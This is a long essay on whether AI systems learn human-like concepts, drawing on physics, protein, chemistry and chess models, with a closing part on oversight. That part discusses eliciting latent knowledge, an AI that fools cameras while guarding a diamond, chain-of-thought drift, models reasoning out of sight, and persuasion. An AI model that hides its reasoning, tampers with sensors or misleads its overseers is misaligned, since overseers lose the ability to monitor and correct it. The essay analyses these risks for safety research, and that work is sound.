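Its best-known result concerns the solar system. SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them for the following weeks. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes stops and moves backwards against the stars. Seen from the Sun, both planets simply go round, and if their orbits are perfect circles, each planet's angle φ follows the rule

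φ(next week) = φ(this week) + constant

The constant is about 6.9 degrees for the Earth and 3.7 degrees for Mars. SciNet's numbers were mixtures of the two planets' Sun-centred angles, although its data contained only directions as seen from Earth.

The researchers had given SciNet a lot of help. They allowed its numbers to change only by adding a constant at each step, so it couldn't use the direction of Mars as seen from Earth as one of them. They also simulated circular orbits, whereas the real Mars speeds up as it nears the Sun. And SciNet only had to work out the angle of Mars, because the data already contained the other half of the answer. The direction from the Sun to the Earth is always exactly opposite to the direction from the Earth to the Sun.

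An astronomer would also give each planet its own angle, but SciNet stored mixtures of the two angles. Their sum grows by 10.6 degrees a week and their difference by 3.2, so mixtures change over time as simply as the separate angles do. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the setup and also found mixtures. The requirement for simple change over time led SciNet to a Sun-centred description, but neither that requirement nor the task favoured separate angles over mixtures.

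### Variables without names

SciNet's input was angles, which astronomers already knew how to measure. *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2021) started from video of nine physical systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, but the state of a simple pendulum can be described by two numbers, its angle and how fast that angle is changing.

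Their program first learns to predict the next frames of a video. It then estimates how many independent quantities its internal activity contains, using a fact about geometry. In a cloud of points that fills d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a small distance r of any point grows in proportion to

rᵈ

Doubling the distance includes about twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a sheet, and sixteen times as many in a four-dimensional cloud. A second network then compresses the activity into as many numbers as the cloud has dimensions.

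A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has four state variables: an angle and a speed for each arm. The program estimated 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022). Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, reasoning that positions and speeds come in pairs. This gave the right answer but relied on human knowledge of mechanics. The program also estimated 8 variables for the lava lamp and 24 for the fire, systems whose true number nobody knows.

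Two of the four variables the program found for the double pendulum loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations of known quantities, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. The videos, the task and the design of the network had not changed, so these determined how many variables the program needed but not which ones it found.

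This is weak evidence for an alternative physics. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the usual quantities from the program's four variables, and it recovered both angles with errors of about 10 degrees. The unnamed variables are therefore probably combinations of familiar ones, much as a falling ball's landing place and time can be used in place of its height and speed.

A change in the learning method can make a program's variables more familiar. Chen and colleagues' variables sometimes jump suddenly during a video. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) describes a method whose variables change continuously. For a single pendulum, one of them closely tracks the angle of the arm. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) applies a similar constraint to fluid flowing past a cylinder, and describes the swirling wake with three smoothly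 changing variables. Without the constraint, the program's variables follow much more disorganised paths. In both studies, engineers got more familiar variables by adding a preference for smooth change, not by giving the program a more human-like task.

### Fifty-nine models of matter

Larger scientific models better show what happens without such close guidance. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some read a molecule as a string of characters, while others take the positions of its atoms and predict its energy and the forces between the atoms. The set also included protein models and a few language models. The researchers gave the models the same structures and measured how similar their representations were, mainly with a version of CKA that counts only near neighbours.

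Models that take strings as input and models that take atomic positions were more alike than the best-matched vision and language models in Huh and colleagues' study. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the most accurate one. The models also needed roughly the same number of independent quantities, about five for a collection of small, stable molecules and about ten for a more varied collection of materials.

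These results fit the idea that good models converge on the structure of the world, but shared tasks would also produce them. The energy models all learned to predict the same kind of quantity, and many trained on the same collection of materials. The string models had different tasks, but the small molecules were all close to their most stable shapes, so a list of a molecule's bonds contained nearly as much information as the positions of its atoms.

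Where the models differed on familiar materials, training data mattered more than architecture. For example, eSEN models trained on one collection were more like models with a different architecture trained on the same collection than like eSEN models trained on another. On large, unfamiliar molecules the pattern reversed, and models with the same architecture were more alike. So architecture had more influence on how models extended what they had learned to new cases.

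The unfamiliar molecules also show that models can agree without being right. Almost all the models predicted these molecules' energies poorly, yet represented the molecules in much the same way overall because they had all missed the same information. Conversely, one family of models, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them differently from the other accurate models.

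A molecule's energy doesn't change when the molecule rotates, so a good model should treat all its orientations alike. Engineers can guarantee this abstraction through a model's architecture or encourage it through training. The architecture of a model called Orb V3 doesn't guarantee it, but one version was trained with a penalty for letting orientation affect its predictions. In the comparison, that version's representations strongly resembled those of models with the guarantee built in, while those of the version trained without the penalty resembled them only weakly.

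### What a protein model's features match

Similarity scores measure how alike models are, but not which concepts they share. Researchers have looked for individual concepts most thoroughly in protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Biologists write the chain as a string of letters, and these models learn by filling in missing letters, a task no person does in ordinary life.

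When two amino acids touch in a folded protein, a change in one often makes a matching change in the other more likely as the protein evolves. Information about which amino acids touch can therefore help a model fill in letters more accurately. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that, in one set of attention heads, up to 63 per cent of the strongest links between amino acids joined neighbours in the folded shape, compared with 1.3 per cent expected by chance. The review cautions that this correlation does not prove the models use shape to make predictions.

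To find more specific concepts, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express another network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. They check whether each feature is active at places in a protein that biologists have labelled. *InterPLM* (2024) used 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure on a model with random connections. Hundreds of its features matched single types of amino acid, but none matched a biological concept, so the biological matches in the trained model must have come from its training.

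*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested two sizes of a model called ESM2 on 476 concepts. A feature matched a concept if its F1 score was above 0.5, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of places where the feature is active that have the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences where the feature is active. The larger model, with 3 billion parameters, had features for 233 of the concepts, or 49 per cent. The smaller one, with 8 million, had features for 15 to 20 per cent. The larger model's features were therefore closer to the way biologists divide up proteins.

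In the larger model, however, at most about 13 per cent of the autoencoder's 20,480 features matched any concept. There were no more than 2,677 matches between a feature and a concept, and one feature can match several concepts.

Many of the unmatched features may be too narrow to match a label. Suppose a feature is active at a fifth of the sites where proteins bind zinc, and nowhere else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33 and it counts as unmatched, even though a biologist would understand it immediately. *InterPLM* reports that features were often much more specific than the database's labels.

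Some unmatched features correspond to biology that the database leaves out. In *InterPLM*, the researchers worked out by hand that one unlabelled group of features detected glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts how well small antibodies withstand heat. Its features detected chemical bonds known to stabilise these proteins, as well as amino acids that nobody had yet linked to stability. Other unmatched features may be artefacts of the autoencoder.

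### A ligand in a ruined binding site

A model can contain many of biologists' concepts without following the physics behind them. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with that of a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* notes that AlphaFold 3 placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (about the width of an atom) of its correct position in 80.5 per cent of cases on a standard test. But its training data may have included similar cases.

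*Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* tested co-folding models on cases that would not occur in nature. The researchers altered the amino acids around a binding site, or parts of the ligand, so that the two should no longer fit. For example, a positively charged amino acid may hold a negatively charged ligand in place. Replacing that amino acid with a negatively charged one should repel the ligand. The models still tended to keep the ligand where it had been, even when the charges were clearly unfavourable or there was not enough room, though they sometimes moved it part of the way out.

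These models seem to rely partly on where particular ligands usually sit in particular kinds of protein. This rule works well for the structures they learn from, but most of those show a ligand that did bind, so training does little to teach the models what would prevent binding. Like the tabletop rule that fails on a cliff, this is a local rule, but it is part of neither folk physics nor chemistry.

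The test is slightly unfair because the task doesn't let the models answer that the ligand does not bind. They have to put it somewhere, and the old site may be as good a guess as any. But this doesn't explain why they placed some atoms where there was too little room, since a model that had learned the physics would at least have avoided those positions.

### Human concepts in a self-taught chess player

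People have had centuries to form concepts about chess, but not about proteins. AlphaZero, another DeepMind system, learned chess purely by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search procedure uses both to explore possible continuations.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in the network. They took some from Stockfish, a chess program whose designers had written rules for judging things like king safety, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for every layer of the network and many stages of its training. The probes could read many of the concepts at least in part. Many did poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly.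 Probes trained on the raw board or on an untrained network also did poorly, so AlphaZero must have computed something related to these concepts.

It also seemed to value the pieces much as people do. The researchers approximated its estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, with the formula

estimate ≈ tanh(w₁ × difference in pawns + w₂ × difference in knights + …)

where tanh is a function that keeps the answer between −1 and 1. They divided each weight by the weight for a pawn. As training went on, the results approached the values that beginners learn, which are 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

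This formula can express only a fixed value for each type of piece, so fitting it gives the best fixed values however the network judges positions. The result shows that the beginner's rule is a good summary of AlphaZero's much subtler judgements, but not that AlphaZero adds up the pieces. Aristotle's physics is similarly a fair summary of how things fall in water.

AlphaZero's concepts differed from Stockfish's in some respects. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. The probe was too favourable to White in 12 of these, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured as part of an exchange. AlphaZero's network had apparently taken the capture into account. Stockfish's scoring rule does not need to, because its search follows exchanges to the end. The two programs' scoring components therefore represent different things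 because they have different tasks, even though the programs play the same game. AlphaZero also did not always become more like Stockfish as it grew more skilled. As training went on, Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read from the network, then harder.

The clearest differences were in the openings. Many experts consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening equally good. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that AlphaZero's network gave each reply after each of four separate training runs.

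| Training run | Knight to f6 | Pawn to a6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 89.2 |
| 2 | 92.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 88.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 7.7 | 85.8 |

The rules of chess make a queen far more useful than a knight, and AlphaZero learned to evaluate such differences much as people do. Where the rules leave two moves about equal, each training run settled on one of them. This pattern supports the world-structure explanation if the "world" is the game of chess. But AlphaZero was also trained to win, which is a human player's goal too, so its task was not wholly unlike a human one.

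### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues mostly searched for concepts people already had, but Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones people lacked. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger, chose different moves. Such positions probably involve something AlphaZero learned late.

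For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen with worse lines it had rejected. They represented a concept as a list of weights, v, on the network's internal activity, z, and required that

v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(rejected line) at every step

where v · z is the weighted sum of the activity. In other words, the concept had to be more strongly present throughout the chosen line. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights can meet this condition, so the method picks one in which most of the weights are zero.

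Next, the researchers checked whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They also checked for novelty by testing whether patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reproduce a concept's weights better than patterns from human games. That eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived.

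Here, "novel" means unusual in human play as AlphaZero represents it, because the comparison used AlphaZero's internal activity for both sets of games. So a grandmaster might understand a "novel" idea but rarely have a chance to use it.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, with no explanation of the concepts themselves. They attempted one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for that set, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

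| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated to the same square. The weakness later made it possible to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade of nine points for six under the piece values taught to beginners. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

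The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is modest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But the gains on eight concepts and losses on two were whole numbers of puzzles, so the standard error must be at least 0.3. The study also had no control group. The researchers acknowledge that the first round may have taught the grandmasters to look for surprising moves in general. Testing some players on concepts they had not studied would have shown how much of the gain came from studying the concepts.

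An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), suggests why AlphaZero's priorities differ from people's. It learned by playing an opponent as good as itself, so it looks for the best move against perfect play. People play opponents who make mistakes, so they may choose a slightly worse move that is harder to answer. A person who is winning tries to simplify the game and finish it before getting tired, but nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded a quick win.

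These differences in the task would explain why AlphaZero puts less weight than people do on extra pieces and a safe king, and more on space and active pieces. But AlphaZero can also calculate far more than a person, and some of its plans may be good only for a player who can do the same. Nobody has separated these explanations. Researchers could try to do so by training the same system against fallible opponents, with a small penalty for every move, and checking whether its priorities became more human.

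### Researchers find what they can look for

A list of the human concepts in a network depends on which concepts researchers tested. In McGrath and colleagues' study, probes usually improved over the first half of AlphaZero's layers, then levelled off or got worse. The later layers, closest to the choice of move, must be computing something else. The researchers split the activity there into its main components without using labels, but could not explain most of them. Their study therefore provides much more information about the part of the network that resembles human chess than about the rest.

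Automatic labelling can hide this problem. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes a 16,384-feature autoencoder for a newer protein model. Agents running on GPT-5 wrote a biological description of every feature. A language model that has to describe every feature will draw on the biology in its training text, whether or not the feature fits. Similarly, the program that searched for a law of force in the orbit network always returned a formula. A stricter test would use each description to predict where its feature will be active in new proteins.

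Schut and colleagues' search did not depend on labels, but it could find only concepts that a weighted sum of the network's activity can express. The researchers kept only those that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from a small number of examples. They discarded 97.6 per cent, probably including any idea that took a hundred thousand games to learn. The grandmasters therefore saw the concepts most likely to make sense to them.

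The selection effect makes networks look more familiar than they are, but an unnamed feature is not necessarily a new concept. Physicists have a complete set of variables for the double pendulum, so Chen and colleagues could check that the program's unnamed variables contained much the same information. Nobody has a complete set for a fire or a protein. When a network trained on one of these systems has a feature that matches none of the concepts researchers tested for, they cannot yet tell whether it is a new concept or a known one in an unfamiliar form.

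## Consequences for people who oversee AI systems

When a protein model has a feature that nobody can name, biologists can take their time over it. People who oversee a working AI system often have to decide quickly whether to let it carry on, and they may rely on its own account of what it is doing. The argument for worrying about unfamiliar abstractions goes like this:

1. Overseers ask questions and read explanations in human concepts.
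2. Some AI systems rely on abstractions that have no human counterpart.
3. So a truthful answer in human concepts may leave out what matters.

The first premise is mostly true, though overseers have other evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well we can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Overseers can read a log of deleted files without any explanation from the system. But somebody still has to decide whether the deletions were a mistake, and that judgment relies on a human concept.

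The second premise is less certain, since the unnamed features in protein models may turn out to be familiar biology. But AI systems do rely on rules that people would not expect, even when ordinary words can express them. For example, co-folding models tend to leave a ligand in its usual place when it no longer fits there. If a chemist could ask such a model why a ligand sits where it does, the answer "because it fits" would be true for most natural proteins, but it would leave out that the model might have put the ligand there even if it didn't fit.

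The conclusion also requires that knowing the omitted information would change the overseer's decision. For example, a passenger who knows that a car's brakes work can decide to ride in it without knowing how they work.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where it is hard to get a truthful answer to even a simple question. An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

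Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might keep thieves out, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. All of these would look fine on video. But the predictor correctly forecast what the camera would show, so it presumably contains some information about the tampering. Getting it to report that information is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

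The owner needs only a truthful answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" and doesn't have to understand how the theft worked. Christiano and colleagues deliberately focus on plain questions like this, so the problem they describe would remain even if human words could express everything that matters.

The natural approach is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions. People would supply the right answers for cases simple enough for them to be sure. Two very different reporters could then get every training question right:

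- A direct translator converts the predictor's information about the room into human concepts and answers from that.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people can see what happened. But if the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is there, and the simulator answers "yes". The training data contain no such cases, because nobody could label them reliably. A probe trained on people's labels has the same weakness, and it may also read information the network doesn't use.

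Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse. If clever thefts fooled the people labelling 2 of 100 training cases, the simulator would match all 100 labels and the translator only 98, so training would favour the simulator. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when Schulze Buschoff and colleagues' model learned some of people's mistakes about block towers.

### Why imitation can be easier than translation

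If the labels are perfect, the learning method determines which of the two reporters training produces, and it may produce the simpler one. At first sight, the translator is simpler, because it needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people get from what they see to what they believe.

In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the predictor records what is at every point in space. Finding the diamond is then easy, because the translator only has to check each point. But suppose the predictor works with molecules, or atoms, or the fields that physicists use to describe atoms. Each step away from human concepts makes "diamond" longer to define, while the model of human belief stays the same size. Roughly,

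size of translator = number of human concepts × average length of a definition

If a model of human belief takes a million symbols to write down and the questions involve 1,000 concepts, the translator is simpler than that model only when its definitions of those concepts average fewer than 1,000 symbols each.

Penalising slow reporters might help more than penalising complex ones. The predictor has already computed what is in the room, so the translator can reuse that work, while the simulator has to compute a person's beliefs from scratch. However, even a simple translation might be slow if the predictor has ten trillion variables. Christiano and colleagues consider this approach more promising, but they have no proof that it works.

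Better-informed overseers could label harder cases, perhaps with help from other AI systems. But the reporter could then learn to simulate a better-informed person, and it would still miss a theft that used physics that person didn't understand. In the worst case, the model that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so a person who adopted it could no longer label the cases.

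*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model with standards of oversight that range from poor to good, then asking it to meet an ideal standard. This would work if the model extended the pattern beyond the best overseer in its training. Whether it would is much the same question as whether a reporter trained on easy cases will be truthful on hard ones.

All this is worst-case reasoning. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can think of a situation in which it fails, however unlikely. They doubt that a real system would represent the world as atoms where people think of objects, and worry more about messy differences that nobody would recognise as differences in level of description.

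They also assume that the predictor has the knowledge, and results on value equivalence give some reason to doubt this. If a perfect fake never changes what the camera will show, a predictor can treat "diamond" and "fake diamond" as the same state without losing accuracy. It must predict that the camera will show a diamond, but it may not represent whether one is there. In that case, no reporter could extract that fact from the predictor. Training on scenes where fakes sometimes crack or fail an inspection would make the distinction useful for prediction.

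### Shared concepts, borrowed words and new ones

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, almost any system that deals with diamonds from the outside will have a concept of them close to ours, and the translation between the two will be short. That would help answer the owner's question, but it would help less in explaining a theft that depended on an obscure fault in a memory chip.

A second advantage of language models is that they can hardly predict human text without something like the concept of a diamond, so the word is available to them. But learning how people use a word does not determine how the model will use it in an answer. Christiano and colleagues note that it may become unclear whether a model's words describe its own information or predict what a person would say.

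People could invent words for concepts that have none. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) add a new word to a language model and adjust only the numbers that represent it, using examples of better and worse responses. One such word controls response length. Another stands for the model's own concept of a good response, so that people can use it in a prompt and study the output.

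Some researchers expect larger models to come to share our concepts without any such effort, but Hewitt and colleagues think the gap will probably widen once systems outperform people, because the systems will then be doing things that people don't yet know how to do. Others think existing words are enough. Hewitt's group replies that long descriptions may be possible, but that it would be hard to discuss houses if we had to describe one every time. A new label also guards against wishful thinking. If researchers find activity that tracks whether a review is positive and call it "sentiment", they will tend to assume that it matches the human idea.

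People who are given a new word for a concept still have to learn what it means. Four grandmasters made some progress in learning AlphaZero's chess concepts, but researchers had picked those concepts for being teachable.

People can even control a model with a word without knowing why the word works. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes a model that had learned a new word for single-sentence answers. When asked for a synonym, the model gave "lack", and adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions made its responses much shorter.

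People can verify some AI outputs without sharing the AI's concepts. A computer can check a formal proof step by step against fixed rules, so mathematicians can rely on the theorem even if none of them can follow the argument. But they still have to understand the theorem's statement and make sure it expresses what they meant. For the vault, someone would have to turn "the diamond is safe" into a formal statement, and a statement about the camera's signal might be provable even if the diamond were gone.

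### Does written reasoning stay readable?

Automatic checks have also changed how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then an answer. A program checks the answer and rewards the model if it is correct. In the simplest version, the model gets no reward for making its reasoning readable to people.

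Overseers would like to read a model's chain of thought because it can reveal a plan before the model acts. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a transformer can do only a limited number of consecutive steps internally, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. But the words in that text might no longer have their ordinary meaning.

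Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure how far a model's language has moved from people's with

drift = average of log [ P(text from people) / P(text from the model) ]

where the average is over what people would write, and the text includes both reasoning and answer. They prove that rewarding only correct answers sets no upper limit on drift, while training a model to imitate a fixed set of written solutions does set one. They also prove that for any limit on drift, a looser limit allows a higher reward.

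The second proof does not show that readable reasoning reduces accuracy. People sometimes get sums wrong, so a model that wrote perfect English and never got a sum wrong would have infinite drift by this measure. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this drift. They reply that if people's usual reasoning leads to a wrong answer, a model that gives the same reasoning and then the right answer must be using the words differently. But the model's written reasoning may instead have little to do with its answer.

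Their experiments address drift more directly. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, either with rewards for correct answers or on written solutions. Three other models then read parts of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it would lead to. A negative number in the last column means rewards produced less readable reasoning than written solutions did.

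| Model | Correct before rewards (%) | Correct after (%) | Difference in readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8 | 23 | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3 | 12 | −0.17 |
| Qwen | 61 | 79 | 0.02 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems it would eventually solve, and its language did not drift. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift comes from having to discover new ways of reasoning, which developers want their most advanced models to do. Their inference is plausible, but the three models differ in other ways, and the readers were small language models rather than people.

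Copies of Llama or Gemma trained separately with rewards were also worse at following one another's reasoning than copies trained on written solutions. Many wordings can lead to a right answer, and each training run settles on its own wording, much as self-play agents develop their own conventions. A second model with the same training may therefore be bad at interpreting the first model's reasoning.

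A model's reasoning can also be readable but have little effect on its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning short at different places to see whether its answer changed. After training with rewards on 40 tasks, the model's answer depended less on its reasoning in 19 of them. In 17, another model was less able to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. The model could learn many of these tasks equally well without writing any reasoning.

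Models may have to rely more on their written reasoning when problems are harder. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that 74 to 88 per cent of the steps written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, were necessary for the answer on five of six tasks. In most general-purpose models the figure was below 18 per cent. Necessary steps can still be unclear, however, and *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can read smoothly while skipping steps that only a strong model could fill in.

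Evidence suggests that the largest models are becoming harder to oversee through their written reasoning. OpenAI had earlier found most advanced reasoning models "fairly monitorable". In September 2026, the company reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers said Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

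These findings do not show that models' concepts are becoming less human, because a model could reason silently in ordinary concepts. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better text prediction and some architecture changes to better reasoning without written steps. It also links reinforcement learning and model-generated training data to greater control over what the written steps contain. Both are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but based on them the researchers expect that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their written steps.

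Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Yu and colleagues rewarded the model for reasoning that mattered to its answer and that another model could use, without reducing its accuracy. A small amount of earlier training on good written solutions also helped. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning that carried information about the model's output. This improved monitoring in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, each for a different reason. Reasoning in a private code could carry just as much information and earn the same reward, so overseers would still need to check that people can read the reasoning.

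### Training models to group things as people do

Developers can also train a model's internal representations to be more like people's. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues did this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), using a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Their choice shows which two pictures they consider most alike.

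Human answers are expensive to collect, so the researchers first adjusted one vision model to predict a large existing set of answers. They then used that model's judgements of a much larger collection of pictures to train other vision models. One of these had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours or textures, but after the training it placed them near other animals.

The biggest change was in comparisons between broad categories. Before training on human judgements, the models chose the same picture as most people 36 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent. After training, they did so 66 to 69 per cent of the time. A single person agreed with the majority 62 per cent of the time, so the trained models matched the majority more often than individual people typically did. Models trained on pictures chosen to reflect people's surroundings matched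 human judgements poorly, so using a more human-like set of pictures did not achieve what training on human judgements did.

Making the models more human-like also made them more useful. In 32 of 40 comparisons, they improved at classifying pictures from only one example of each class. Their accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that people recognize but vision models usually misclassify.

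People are good at recognising everyday objects, so learning from them is likely to help models do the same. It might make models worse at tasks where people are reliably wrong, and Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human judgement is flawed and that perfect agreement with it may not be desirable. They also did not test whether people could question the retrained models more effectively. A model that groups a lizard with other animals may still be unable to explain a plan in terms that an overseer can check.

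### The cost of resemblance

A model with folk-like concepts is easier to question, but it may share its overseers' mistakes. Suppose an overseer misses 10 per cent of the faults in a set of engineering plans, and so does the AI system that double-checks them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of the faults will get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 10 per cent will, and the second check will find nothing new. For example, if a reviewer wrongly believes that a crate dropped from a moving aircraft falls straight down, an AI system with the same belief will not catch the error.

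The best checker would therefore use concepts that people can understand without making human errors. These aims may conflict, because a model that learns from people's answers learns their errors along with their concepts. Developers could train a model on correct answers where available and use human judgements mainly to teach it how to describe the results. The model could then predict the crate's path from Newton's laws and still explain it in terms of an aircraft, a crate and a field.

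A system that knows what people notice, expect and want can explain itself in terms that suit them, but it can also use that knowledge to persuade them of something false. In the vault example, this could happen without anyone intending it. The system searches for actions whose results people will approve of, so the better it predicts their approval, the better it can find results that merely look good. A system may not even need human-like reasoning about minds to persuade people. According to *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, models can do so without using that reasoning to plan what to say.

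### Folk psychology where it does not fit

Overseers can also make the opposite mistake of taking something else for a human mind. Techno 之王 (2026), in *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("People find it harder and harder to understand AI"), describes the work of Bronson Schoen, an Apollo Research researcher who reads the hidden reasoning of advanced models. Words such as "illusions", "vantage" and "disclaim" became far more common in that reasoning as training went on. Schoen estimates that the words had close to their ordinary English meaning about a third of the time. The rest of the time, their meaning was too vague to determine.

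The word "illusions" in a model's reasoning may sometimes be an admission of deceit, but it also turned up in the middle of mathematics with no apparent connection to the problem. If a user asks the model why it keeps writing "illusions", it may deny ever having used the word. The article's proposed explanation is that the model treats its reasoning and its replies to users as separate channels, whereas the same denial from a person would suggest lying or forgetting.

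Folk psychology may also predict models' behaviour less well than people's. McGeer argues that it works for people partly because they learn to give reasons and then try to act on them. Developers can train a chatbot to give reasons that people approve of without training it to act on those reasons. Its explanation of one decision could then sound reasonable but be a poor guide to its next decision.

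Giving up folk psychology altogether would be just as unwise. Language models learn from people's words, and treating one as if it had beliefs and goals often predicts what it will do. Dennett judges this strategy by how well it predicts behavior, and overseers can apply the same test to each system. They can write down what a model would do in a changed situation if it had the goal it appears to have, then make the change and see whether the prediction holds.
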